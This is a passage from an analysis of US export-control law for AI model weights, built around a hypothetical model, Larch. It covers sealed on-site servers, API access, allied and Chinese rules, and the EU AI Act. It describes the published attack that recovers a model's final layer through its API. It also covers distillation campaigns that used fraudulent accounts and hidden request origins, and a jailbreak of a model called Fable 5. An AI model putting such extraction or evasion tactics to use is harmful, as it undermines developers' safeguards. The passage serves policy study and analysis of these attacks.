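Suppose a bank wants to use Larch without sending its data to Harrow, so Harrow installs a server in the bank's building. Like the pocket translator, the server holds encrypted weights that only a protected chip inside it can run. The bank has a copy and can use it unobserved, but unlike most holders of weights, it can't retrain the model, inspect it or run it on another machine.

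*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes several ways to build something like this, each with problems. Tying a model to particular chips requires specialised, secure hardware that smaller organisations may not be able to afford. Splitting the model between the customer's machines and the provider's slows it down, and the customer might be able to reconstruct the provider's part. A third method lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it, but existing versions can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, and gpt-oss-120b is more than a thousand times larger.

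If the seal holds, Harrow can put its filter inside the protected part of the server, where the bank can't remove it. The server could also count refusals and shut itself down after 20, though Harrow would have to make sure that nobody could reset the count by restarting the machine. Harrow still would not see the requests, so it might never learn that someone at the bank had found a jailbreak.

Whether Harrow can cut the bank off depends on the server's design. If the server needs a new key from Harrow every month, Harrow can refuse to send one, and the bank is left with an encrypted file that it can't run. If the server needs no further contact with Harrow, the bank can keep using Larch for as long as the hardware lasts.

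## Whether API access lets users rebuild the model

Harrow can keep Larch's weights on its own servers or seal them inside the bank's, but it sends out answers all day, and customers can save them. If a big enough collection of answers is all anyone needs to rebuild Larch, Harrow is slowly giving the model away. The argument runs:

1. Anyone who can use Larch can collect its answers.
2. A developer can train a copy of Larch on those answers.
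3. The developer can post the copy's weights, and anyone can then download and change them.
4. Open access to Larch therefore puts Larch in the public's hands eventually.

A "copy" of Larch could mean its own weights or a different model that behaves somewhat like it. Researchers treat these as separate problems. *JudgeStealer* (2026), a paper on imitating models that grade other models' work, calls recovering weights or other internal parts "component extraction" and imitating behaviour "functionality extraction".

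### Recovering the weights

To choose its next word fragment, a language model scores every fragment in its vocabulary. It computes the scores by multiplying a list of numbers that summarises the text so far by its final layer, a table of weights. The summary is much shorter than the list of scores. In the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA, an open-weight model, the summary has 4,096 numbers and there are 32,000 scores.

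Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this difference in length to recover the final layer of models they could access only through an API. If W is the final layer and each column of H is the summary for one prompt, the scores form a matrix Q = W·H. Q never has more independent columns than the summary has numbers, however many prompts the attacker tries. The attacker therefore adds prompts until the number of independent columns stops growing, and that number is the length of the summary. A standard factorisation of Q then gives W·G, where G is an unknown square matrix, so the attacker has the final layer except for a change of coordinates.

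OpenAI's API returned only the probabilities of the five most likely fragments, but it let customers raise or lower the scores of fragments they chose. The researchers raised four fragments at a time into the top five and compared each with a fixed reference, until they had worked out every fragment's score.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" (2024) reports extracting the final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12, with OpenAI's permission. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, it reports finding only the length of the vector that the final layer takes as input, at a cost of $200 and $800. It estimates that extracting the layer itself would cost $2,000 and $8,000.

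The final layer holds a small share of a large model's weights. In the 7-billion-weight LLaMA it has 4,096 × 32,000 weights, or about 131 million, which is less than 2 per cent of the total. In the 65-billion-weight version the share is about 0.4 per cent. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the earlier layers, and no immediate practical use for the layer they had extracted. They deleted the data, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

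Earlier researchers had recovered nearly exact copies of much smaller and simpler networks. For language models, the 2024 attack still seems to be the fullest published recovery, judging by how two later papers describe it. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), a paper on making a model's answers less useful for copying, calls it a recovery of "partial weights", and *JudgeStealer* cites it as an example of component extraction. An attacker who recovered more might not disclose it.

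The attack shows that API access can reveal some of a model's weights. Carlini and colleagues learned weights from one layer of babbage, and BIS could plausibly call that a release of that layer. But the attack took up to 40 million queries. A customer who asked babbage to finish a sentence learned nothing about its weights, so the attack is a poor reason to treat every subscription as a release.

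### Training on the answers

In distillation, a developer sends prompts to a strong model, the teacher, saves its answers, and adjusts the weights of another model, the student, until it answers similarly. This doesn't recover the teacher's weights, and the student may have a different size and architecture. *JudgeStealer* describes an attack called Model Leeching, in which researchers collected ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo's answers on one task and trained a much smaller model to match it on that task. Companies also distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

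Besides training the student on the teacher's finished answers, a developer can have the teacher grade the student's attempts and then reward the better ones. Developers also want the teacher's reasoning trace, the working that a model writes out before its answer, because the student can learn from it how to reach the answer. Anthropic therefore gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the original.

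To distill a model, a user still needs another capable model to train on its answers. Developers first build a model's basic abilities in pretraining, which takes enormous computing power, then refine them in post-training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), said that blocking distillation mainly affects post-training, while limits on computing power affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. Larch's answers would therefore be much more useful to a laboratory that already has a good model than to a hobbyist.

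### What Anthropic and OpenAI alleged in 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI wrote to a House committee on competition with China. According to The News, OpenAI said that accounts associated with employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had used third-party routers to hide where their requests came from, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs for distillation. VOA reports that OpenAI later said it had disrupted an effort to extract its models' protected reasoning, and linked part of it to people associated with another Chinese developer, Moonshot.

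Anthropic first accused three companies on 23 February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It added Alibaba in a letter to two senators dated 10 June, which is quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave larger figures in September. All the numbers in the table are Anthropic's own claims.

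| Statement | Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | about 24,000 for all three companies | weeks to months |
| February | Moonshot | over 3.4 million | as above | weeks to months |
| February | MiniMax | over 13 million | as above | weeks to months |
| June | Alibaba | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | 22 April to 5 June |
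| September | Alibaba | over 151 million | nearly 5,000 in one of two groups | May to July |
| September | Moonshot | over 23 million | 5,380 in one operation | May to July |
| September | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | no figure | 14 days in July |
| September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 273 in one operation | 17 days in June and July |
| September | Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 days in March and April |

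The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together. Not every exchange is a training example either. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' questions to Claude, showed the customers Claude's replies as if their own models had written them, and saved exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected.

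Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it sells a competing product and asked Congress to penalise the laboratories responsible.

If the figures are right, the campaigns were hard to spot one account at a time. The June figures for Alibaba average about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day, which a busy programmer might easily make. Individual accounts may have varied a lot, since Anthropic was closing them as it found them. The campaign in the September report was more conspicuous at its peak, when some 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 860 each. A rule like Harrow's, which closes an account after 20 refusals, would do little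 to stop these campaigns, because most of the requests look harmless and the filter would be unlikely to refuse them.

Wide access helps a distiller in two ways. A distillation campaign is harder to spot among the many users of a large public service, and Anthropic reports no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. Wide access also creates records of customers' conversations that a distiller can buy. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors, so a developer can train on a model's answers without opening an account. But thirty million people who each ask Larch about their own work haven't rebuilt it, because that requires someone to gather the answers in bulk and train a model on them.

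### The replies from China and Washington

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the February accusations when TechInformed reported on them. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in June. Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, called distillation a widely adopted technique and accused Anthropic of trying to stop others from advancing the way it had, according to Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reported that the Chinese government rejected the claims and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used them to hold back Chinese development.

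Moonshot gave a more specific denial, telling a Chinese newspaper in July that its Kimi K3 model had improved because of original changes to the architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Both sides could be partly right, since a company can redesign a model and also train it on Claude's answers.

The US government sided with the American companies. In an April memo, the White House official Michael Kratsios accused foreign actors, including China, of running distillation campaigns. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which named six companies and said they probably acted with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies advised American developers to look for suspicious patterns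 of use, share what they found, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers.

The advisory gives the accusations official support, but some of its details are odd. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. They also list gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download, among the models that Moonshot distilled.

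They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026. Because of the June order, Fable 5 had been available for only three days before July. That left Moonshot very little time to collect data, though perhaps enough for a company with thousands of accounts.

The agencies described the campaigns as breaches of the American companies' terms of use, which is different from saying that Anthropic exported Claude each time it answered one of these accounts.

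### How much ability carries over

The three agencies called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". According to ASIS International, Kratsios claimed only that distilled products could seem to match the originals on certain benchmarks while costing far less. A student model can do well on the tests its developer trained it for and still perform worse than the teacher model on other tasks.

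Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* reported that Anthropic could not precisely quantify the gains, though its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, called them "meaningful" and "substantial." In September, Anthropic said its own experiments had produced significant improvements with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. It also said that a distilled model could gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects, and that Claude's safeguards did not carry over to the distilled model. If so, someone who distills Larch and posts the new model's weights may spread some of the dangerous abilities that controls on Larch's weights are meant to contain.

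Independent research doesn't yet provide a good check on this. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that early attacks needed millions of queries and newer ones need fewer. But Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, write that researchers have tested attacks and defences with such different models, budgets and goals that the results are hard to compare. They built a common test of six attacks and ten defences. It includes attackers who paraphrase the protected answers, or translate them into another language and back, before training on them. Tests like these can show which methods work better than others, but not how much of Kimi K3 came from Claude.

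The strongest outside evidence may be the delay of Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which the company had planned to release in November 2026. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that American companies' better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason (The Business Times carried the story). If losing access to the American models' answers slows the next model, those answers were probably useful. However, the source was anonymous, and new limits on computing power threatened to delay the model further.

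Distillation probably gives a capable laboratory a real shortcut, particularly in skills such as coding and reasoning. The evidence doesn't show that the resulting model matches the original, and the provider can make distillation slower and more expensive.

### How good the object-code comparison is

The Commerce Department could still argue that access amounts to a release because foreigners might distil the model. The Harvard Law Review essay responded with a comparison to object code, which stays outside the deemed-export rule even though people can, with a lot of work, recover source code from it.

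Comparing distillation to reverse engineering object code favors Commerce more than present facts warrant. Someone with object code has the entire program on her own machine and can take it apart in private, with as many attempts as she likes. Someone distilling a model has to query it through a provider that may be monitoring her, and she ends up with a different model from the original.

The comparison with object code is vulnerable because BIS wrote the object code exclusion into the regulation, so officials don't have to infer it from how hard reverse engineering is. No similar exclusion exists for APIs, and Commerce could argue that BIS would have written one if it had wanted to exempt them. Anthropic would do better to rely mainly on the definition of a release and use object code as a supporting example.

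### If distillation becomes cheap and reliable

Suppose someone writes a program that queries Larch for an afternoon, costs $50 to run, and produces a model that can do everything Larch can.

The essay's point about laborious extraction would then be much weaker. But the exclusion for object code would still apply even if a perfect decompiler existed, because its wording doesn't depend on how hard decompiling is, and BIS would have to amend the rule to change that. A court could likewise say that easier distillation changes what customers can do with Larch's answers but not what they receive.

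Commerce would have a better case than it has now, though. If a recipient has a locked copy of a program, BIS already treats the software key much like the program itself. Commerce could argue that a foreign laboratory with its own base model is in a similar position, and that Larch's answers serve as the key. Harrow could reply that a key unlocks the program BIS controls, whereas the answers help the laboratory produce new weights that Harrow never had.

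Commerce might do better to argue that the answers are technology, meaning information necessary to develop an item. A single answer about a spreadsheet isn't necessary to develop anything like Larch, but ten million answers might be. This theory would let BIS restrict bulk collection and leave ordinary customers alone, which fits the danger much better than a ban on all foreign users. But Larch's answers might not be strictly necessary if the distiller could have used another company's model. BIS would also have to explain why it wanted to control the resulting model after taking weights off its list in November 2026.

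None of this would make Larch published. If a customer distils Larch in breach of Harrow's terms and posts the result as Sapling, then Sapling is published, because anyone can download it and pass it on. Larch's own weights have not been released, so the definition applies to them as before, even if Sapling answers every question exactly as Larch would. The result could be different only if the customer recovered Larch's actual weights and posted those, which would raise the same unsettled question as a theft.

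Sapling could make the control on Larch pointless. Harrow could then argue by comparing the two models, and its success would depend on how good Sapling was. A student model clearly weaker than its teacher would not have been enough for the exemption in the 2025 rule.

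## Whether a comparable service can make a control pointless

A rival does not have to copy Larch to weaken the case for controlling it. The foreign company in Harrow's example trained its own model, which is about as good as Larch, and sells API access to it. Harrow could stop claiming that Larch is public and argue instead that the control is futile:

1. The government controls Larch's weights to deny a capability to certain foreign buyers.
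2. Those buyers can already get the capability through the foreign company's API.
3. Denying people something they can get elsewhere achieves nothing.
4. The control on Larch's weights therefore achieves nothing.

Whether a comparable service makes a control pointless depends on what the control is for and on how good and durable the substitute is, not on the meaning of "published".

### What a control on weights denies

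In 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security left APIs alone so that people around the world could keep using the most advanced models. Harrow's argument depends on a different aim, keeping Larch's answers from foreign buyers, who could have got them from Larch itself. If a foreign API that sells similar answers is enough to make the control pointless, the control was pointless from the first day because Larch's own API was already selling them.

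BIS was trying to keep foreign buyers from getting a copy of the weights, and a subscription to the foreign company's service does not give them a copy of any model's weights.

The argument is much stronger against a control on use than against a control on weights. Commerce withheld answers through its June 2026 order to Anthropic, and people who lost access could look for similar answers elsewhere. A comparable service can therefore make that kind of control pointless, but a control on weights generally keeps its purpose until somebody offers comparable weights.

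### How good the substitute is

Two models with the same test score can give a particular buyer very different help. Suppose the buyer wants to attack a power company's computers. If the foreign company filters requests as strictly as Harrow does, he will get little from either service but would gain a lot from Larch's weights, because he could remove the safeguards. If the foreign company filters nothing, he can already get much of what he wants, so Harrow's argument is strongest when the foreign service is most dangerous.

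Some buyers won't use a foreign service for their most sensitive work. A defence ministry that sends secret plans to another country's servers has to trust the provider, its staff and its government. With Larch's weights, the ministry could run the model in its own building.

The service can also end, and who can end it depends on where the buyer gets the capability:

| Source of the capability | Who can cut the buyer off |
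|---|---|
| Larch's API | Harrow or the US government |
| Another American company's API | That company or the US government |
| A foreign company's API | That company or its own government |
| Weights the buyer has already downloaded | Nobody |

If the only comparable services are American, the US government could in principle restrict all of them. Harrow would then have shown that the government's controls are incomplete, which is as much a reason to extend them as to drop them. The US government has less power over a foreign provider, though it may have some, for instance if the provider rents American chips or is based in an allied country.

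The claim that denying people what they can get elsewhere "achieves nothing" is also too strong. Judge Richey pointed out in *Karn* that a foreign intelligence target with one encryption product still gains something from having a second to choose from.

Harrow can fairly reply that a control could do more harm than good if it denies foreign buyers very little. If customers who want their own copy of a model go to the foreign company instead, that company can spend the money it earns on a better model. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in its 2025 rule that ECRA, the export control statute, treats American technological leadership as a national security interest and requires officials to keep evaluating how controls affect it.

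### The foreign-availability procedure

Exporters can make a version of the futility argument to the government under Part 768 of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*. If BIS refuses a licence application on national security grounds, the exporter has 90 days to claim that the buyer can get a comparable item from a foreign source. An exporter can also ask BIS at any time to lift a control altogether. Once BIS accepts a claim and starts an assessment, the Secretary of Commerce has four months to decide.

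Few exporters seem to use the procedure. In *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request*, an undated notice about the paperwork, the Bureau of Industry and Security expected two respondents, who would need 255 hours each.

Harrow probably could not have used Part 768 against the 2025 control, because it applies only to items that the government controls for national security purposes. The control list gives one or more official reasons for each entry, and BIS listed weights under "regional stability" and, for a few countries, "anti-terrorism". Harrow could have argued that BIS defended the rule on national security grounds throughout. But Part 768 also uses the phrase "national security export controls", which seems to refer to the official category, so BIS would probably have rejected the claim.

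The four criteria for foreign availability are still a useful checklist. The table applies them to the foreign company's API and, for contrast, to an open-weight model that a foreign laboratory has posted online.

| Criterion | Foreign API | Foreign open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Available in fact | The answers are, but the weights are not | Yes, wherever people can download it |
| Non-US source | Yes | Yes, though an American website may host the files |
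| Sufficient quantity | Depends on the provider's capacity and whom it will serve | One copy is enough for a buyer with the chips to run it |
| Comparable quality | Possibly in ability, but the service may not last | Possibly in ability, but perhaps not in technical characteristics |

Harrow would have trouble with the API column from the start, because Part 768 compares one "item" with another, and a service is not an item. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepts an advertisement in a foreign country as evidence that an item is for sale there. The foreign company advertises its API everywhere, but those advertisements would prove only that it sells a service.

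To meet the quality test, the foreign item must have the characteristics that the control list specifies and resemble the controlled item in key respects. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, these respects include function, technological approach, performance, and "maintainability and service life". The last criterion was surely written with machines that wear out in mind, but it also separates a copy of a model from a subscription to it. A ministry with a copy of Larch's weights can run them for as long as it has working computers, whereas it can use an API only for as long as the provider chooses to offer it.

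An open-weight model lasts as long as Larch's weights would, but it might not have the listed characteristics. The 2025 entry for weights specified a model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that the most used to train any Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 was about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of that threshold. An official who read the entry strictly could find that a Chinese model was not comparable to Larch even if it answered every question equally well.

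The criterion of sufficient quantity is hard to apply to weights. For countries on a list that includes China and Russia, the quantity is sufficient if it meets the country's military needs. When an exporter appeals against a refused licence, the Secretary can approve only the quantities in the application, so that a series of small approvals doesn't end the control. This limit makes sense for machine tools, but a buyer who lawfully receives one copy of Larch's weights can make a thousand more, so there is no small quantity for the Secretary to approve.

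### The 2025 exemption for weaker models

The 2025 rule included its own comparison between models, in a note to 4E091, the list entry for weights. BIS has since removed the entry, but the note shows how such a comparison can be made in exact terms.

Under the note, BIS did not control a closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one. Capability was judged by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. An exporter could determine for itself whether a model fell below this threshold, relying on guidance from BIS or on a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or it could ask BIS to decide.

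In a hypothetical case, the best published model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and officials treat that figure as N. One company has a closed model, A, trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Another has a closed model, C, trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶.

| What A's developer does | N | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps A to itself | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Controlled | Controlled |
| Sells API access to anyone in the world | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Controlled | Controlled |
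| Publishes A's weights | 2 × 10²⁶ | Outside the EAR | No longer controlled by 4E091 |

C stays under control however many people use A through its API. If A's developer publishes A's weights, C's developer may export C the same day, even though C hasn't changed. This fits the reason the Bureau of Industry and Security gave for the exemption, since a thief doesn't need C's weights if A's are free to download, but would still need them if A were available only by subscription.

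The note did not match that reasoning perfectly, because it was based on the number of training operations, while BIS was concerned with ability. A closed model D, trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, could use secret methods that make it better than the best published model. The note would have freed D from the control because D used fewer than N operations, although a thief would have had good reason to steal it. BIS knew this could happen, since it wrote in the same rule that proprietary advances let developers of closed models get more ability from the same amount of computing.

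The note could also exempt too little. If a laboratory publishes a model that equals A but took only 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, N may fall to that figure, which is below the 10²⁶ at which the control begins. The note would then exempt nothing, and A and C would both stay under control even though anyone could download a model as good as A. Officials could avoid this by estimating N from the number of operations a typical developer would need, but the note contained no such instruction. Read literally, it would have given American exporters less relief the more efficiently foreign laboratories trained their open-weight models.

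A second note covered companies that download a published model, train it further and keep the new weights private. BIS did not control those weights if the extra training used no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of N, whichever was higher. In the invented case, 25 per cent of N is 3 × 10²⁵, so that is the limit. A company that adds 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to the published model has a closed model with a total of 1.45 × 10²⁶, and it can export the weights without a licence. If it adds 4 × 10²⁵, it needs a licence to export them. If A's developer then publishes A, the limit rises to 5 × 10²⁵ and the second version no longer needs a licence.

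### Measuring what a model adds

Researchers who study marginal risk ask a similar question in more detail. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* says risk assessors should identify a specific threat, describe how serious it already is and how well people can defend against it, and only then look for evidence of the risk that open models add. They should also consider how easily people could defend against that added risk, and state their assumptions and uncertainties.

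The result depends heavily on what the assessor compares the model with. Suppose a foreign buyer attempts 100 hacking exercises and, in these invented results, completes:

- 10 with a search engine;
- 40 with the best model he can download;
- 70 with the foreign company's API;
- 72 with Larch's weights.

Larch's weights add 62 exercises compared with the search engine, 32 compared with the downloadable model, and 2 compared with the API. Harrow will naturally quote the API figure.

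That figure assumes that the API stays open to the buyer for as long as he would use Larch. If it closes, he falls back on the downloadable model, and Larch's weights are worth 32 exercises to him. With a 90 per cent chance that the API stays open, the expected difference is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 32, or 5. With a 50 per cent chance, it is 17. The difference also returns to 32 if the API stays open but the foreign company starts refusing most hacking requests, because the buyer then does better with the downloadable model.

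So a foreign API is relevant to a marginal-risk assessment, but officials should discount it for the chance that it will close or become stricter, which they don't need to do for weights that anyone can download. The figures also leave out what the buyer might achieve by retraining Larch, which the API does not allow.

Developers can apply this argument to their own safeguards. Harrow's safety policy might let it relax a safeguard once a rival offers a comparable model without one. If the rival has only opened an API, Harrow can loosen its own filter and tighten it again if the rival's service closes, but it can't undo publishing Larch's weights.

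When BIS left open weights uncontrolled in 2025, it cited a 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce Department agency. BIS said the government would keep monitoring these models and would consider acting if the risks grew. Officials could use that monitoring to decide when to stop the next release, but it would not help with models whose weights had already been released.

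### Anthropic's claim that other models could do the same

When Anthropic objected to Commerce's order in June 2026, it said that rival models could also find the software flaws that the Fable 5 jailbreak had exposed.

Anthropic's comparison with other services was at least relevant, because the order restricted the use of a service. If a foreigner could use another company's model to find the same flaws, cutting off his access to Fable would not have protected the software.

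But the claim covers only the flaws that one jailbreak revealed. A model that is no better than its rivals at finding those flaws might be much better at finding others, or at turning a flaw into a working attack. If the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, as David Sacks claimed, an official would want to know whether other models could do that, and a list of known flaws wouldn't show it. A fair test would give several models the same software and requests, with their safeguards on, and count how often each produced a working attack.

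The strength of Anthropic's argument also depends on which models it had in mind. If they were American services, Commerce could have sent their owners similar letters. If their availability were enough to excuse Anthropic's model from control, two companies with equally dangerous models could each escape control by citing the other's, even though the government could restrict both. Anthropic could still reasonably complain that Commerce had singled it out, and that the order would do little good until the others were restricted too. If the comparable models were foreign, or had weights that anyone could download, Anthropic's argument would have been considerably stronger.

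Commerce lifted its controls after 18 days without settling the point. It lifted those on Fable after Anthropic added new safeguards, according to Potkin (2026) in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, a Reuters report. This suggests officials cared more about whether the jailbreak still worked than about whether rival models were as good.

### Whether China will keep supplying the alternative

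Many of the foreign models that an American company might point to are Chinese, so Harrow's argument depends partly on what the Chinese government allows. In July 2026 it was unclear whether the government would keep letting foreigners use them. According to Potkin, China's commerce ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others over the previous month about limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models. Two of her sources said the discussions covered both closed models and more open ones. Officials had not settled the scope of any limits, which might apply only to future models.

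The draft that the ministry published on 16 October was milder than those talks had suggested. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposed controls cover 23 AI technologies, including models that a company deploys overseas, but not access through APIs, websites and apps. Technology already in the public domain would also be exempt.

For models, the draft would require a licence to export core technology such as weights, source code and architecture. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that this would apply to a model that meets any one of these conditions:

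- its developer trained it with at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, which are mostly weights;
- it ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

The ranking condition works like the 2025 American exemption, since a model can drop out of the top ten as others improve. But the two size conditions are fixed, so a very large model would need a licence even after many others had overtaken it. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.

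ChinaTalk reports that the rankings may include "global call volume", meaning how often people use a model, as well as ability. A Chinese version of Larch might then need an export licence for its weights because so many people used its API. The Chinese draft would therefore make heavy use a reason to impose a control, which is the opposite of what Harrow argues.

If the draft becomes law, foreigners could keep using Chinese models as services, so an American company could still cite them when the government restricts a service. The effect on the supply of new weights is less certain. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), an article in a state newspaper, says that developers who release models openly would get automatic licences, valid as soon as they file. If so, the licence would be little more than a notification, but the requirement would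 allow Beijing to start refusing licences later.

China already requires companies to register before they export any listed technology. Licensing a model's weights to a foreign user is one example, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an article by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). In early December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the main controls as proposals.

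Developers may stop publishing weights without being ordered to. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba presented its latest flagship Qwen model in November without releasing the weights. They connect this with the proposed ban, but Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons. Anyone can still download the earlier Qwen models, but a company that wants to compare its own model with the best published one needs published models to keep improving.

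### How long a capability is available only as a service

A capability often reaches the public first as a service, and another developer later publishes weights that can do roughly the same. During the time between the two, called the lag of open-weight models, a control on weights can still keep foreign buyers from getting their own copy of the capability, no matter how many of them subscribe to the service.

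If Larch goes on sale in January and somebody publishes comparable weights in September, the lag is eight months. A control on Larch's weights is most useful during those months. After September, it does little to restrict buyers who can run the published model. But by then Harrow has probably released a better model, which starts a new lag. If the lag stays at eight months, the control would always withhold roughly the last eight months of progress.

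On that timetable, the foreign-availability procedure would be too slow to help Harrow much. If BIS started an assessment on the day the comparable weights appeared, the Secretary would have until January to decide, and by then Larch would be a year old. The 2025 exemption was faster because it applied as soon as the comparison favoured the exporter.

The length of the lag therefore matters a good deal when deciding whether to control weights. If it is a few weeks, the control costs American companies sales and hardly delays anyone. If it is two years, defenders have time to use a model to find and fix software flaws before attackers have their own copies. If the leading developers stop publishing, the capability may remain available only as a service indefinitely.

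Evidence suggests that the lag could move in either direction. In July, Potkin described Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as close to the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. ChinaTalk expects the Chinese draft rules to encourage companies to rush out large models before the rules become final, because weights that are already public would be exempt. That would temporarily shorten the lag. It would lengthen if other companies followed Alibaba in withholding the weights of their flagship models.

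An average score can also misstate the lag in the ability that worries a government. According to Ding and Anderson, Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. If developers do this to models whose weights they publish, those models could catch up with Larch on general benchmarks but remain well behind it at attacking computers. Because the 2025 exemption used an aggregate of widely used benchmarks, it could have exempted the weights of a closed American model with full hacking ability if a published model without that ability had matched it on everything else.

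## How other laws treat a thing that is used but not handed over

Harrow's customers use Larch without ever receiving it, which repeatedly causes difficulty under American export law. EU legislators faced the same difficulty when deciding whether a model that people use over the internet is on the European market, as did free-software programmers when deciding what obligations a company has to people who use its program through a website. European patent judges faced a related problem with a product that anyone can buy but only its manufacturer can make. None of their answers binds BIS, but their reasons help show when access should count as availability.

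### On the European market, but not open

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company does this when it first makes a model available there, which means supplying it "for distribution or use" in the course of business, with or without charge. A developer that sells only API access supplies the model for use, even though it distributes no copies.

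Recital 97, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the EU's AI Act, lists APIs among the ways to place a model on the market, along with software libraries, downloads and physical copies. The Commission's guidelines add cloud services, phone apps and website chatbots. Neither is binding on its own, so the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently, but the words "or use" are in the Act's definition itself.

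Harrow therefore places Larch on the European market as soon as someone in Lisbon can subscribe, even though the weights stay in Virginia. On BIS's older advice, Harrow exports only Larch's answers to that customer. These positions are compatible because the European duties apply when a company supplies a model, whereas Harrow exports Larch only if it sends or reveals the model to someone.

The EU had good reason to apply the AI Act to models that people can use but not download. The Act requires a provider to document its model, inform businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, those businesses need the information to understand the model's limits and meet their own legal duties. A company that builds a recruitment tool on Larch's API needs it at least as much as one that downloads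 a model, because it can't examine the weights. If the Act covered only downloadable models, a developer could also avoid it by keeping its weights private.

Elsewhere in the Act, one exemption depends on publishing the weights. Under Article 53(2), a provider can skip the technical documentation for authorities and for businesses that build on its model. To qualify, it must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish the model's parameters, including the weights, and information about its architecture and use. The European Commission gives two reasons for this exemption: open models help research and the economy, and a model released in this way is already highly transparent. But weights reveal little about the training data, so even open-source providers must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of that data.

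API access gives outsiders much less of this transparency, and Harrow cannot claim the relief however many people subscribe. The Commission treats a model as monetised, and so outside the relief, if the provider hosts it exclusively on its own site and either charges for access or shows users paid advertisements. Dropping both the fee and any advertisements would not qualify Harrow for the relief, because the weights would still be private.

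The European test for openness is in some ways stricter than the American test for publication. Some licences let anyone download and share a model but require companies with more than a certain number of monthly users to ask for permission. That condition disqualifies a model from the European relief, but the model might still be "published" under the EAR because the condition restricts only use.

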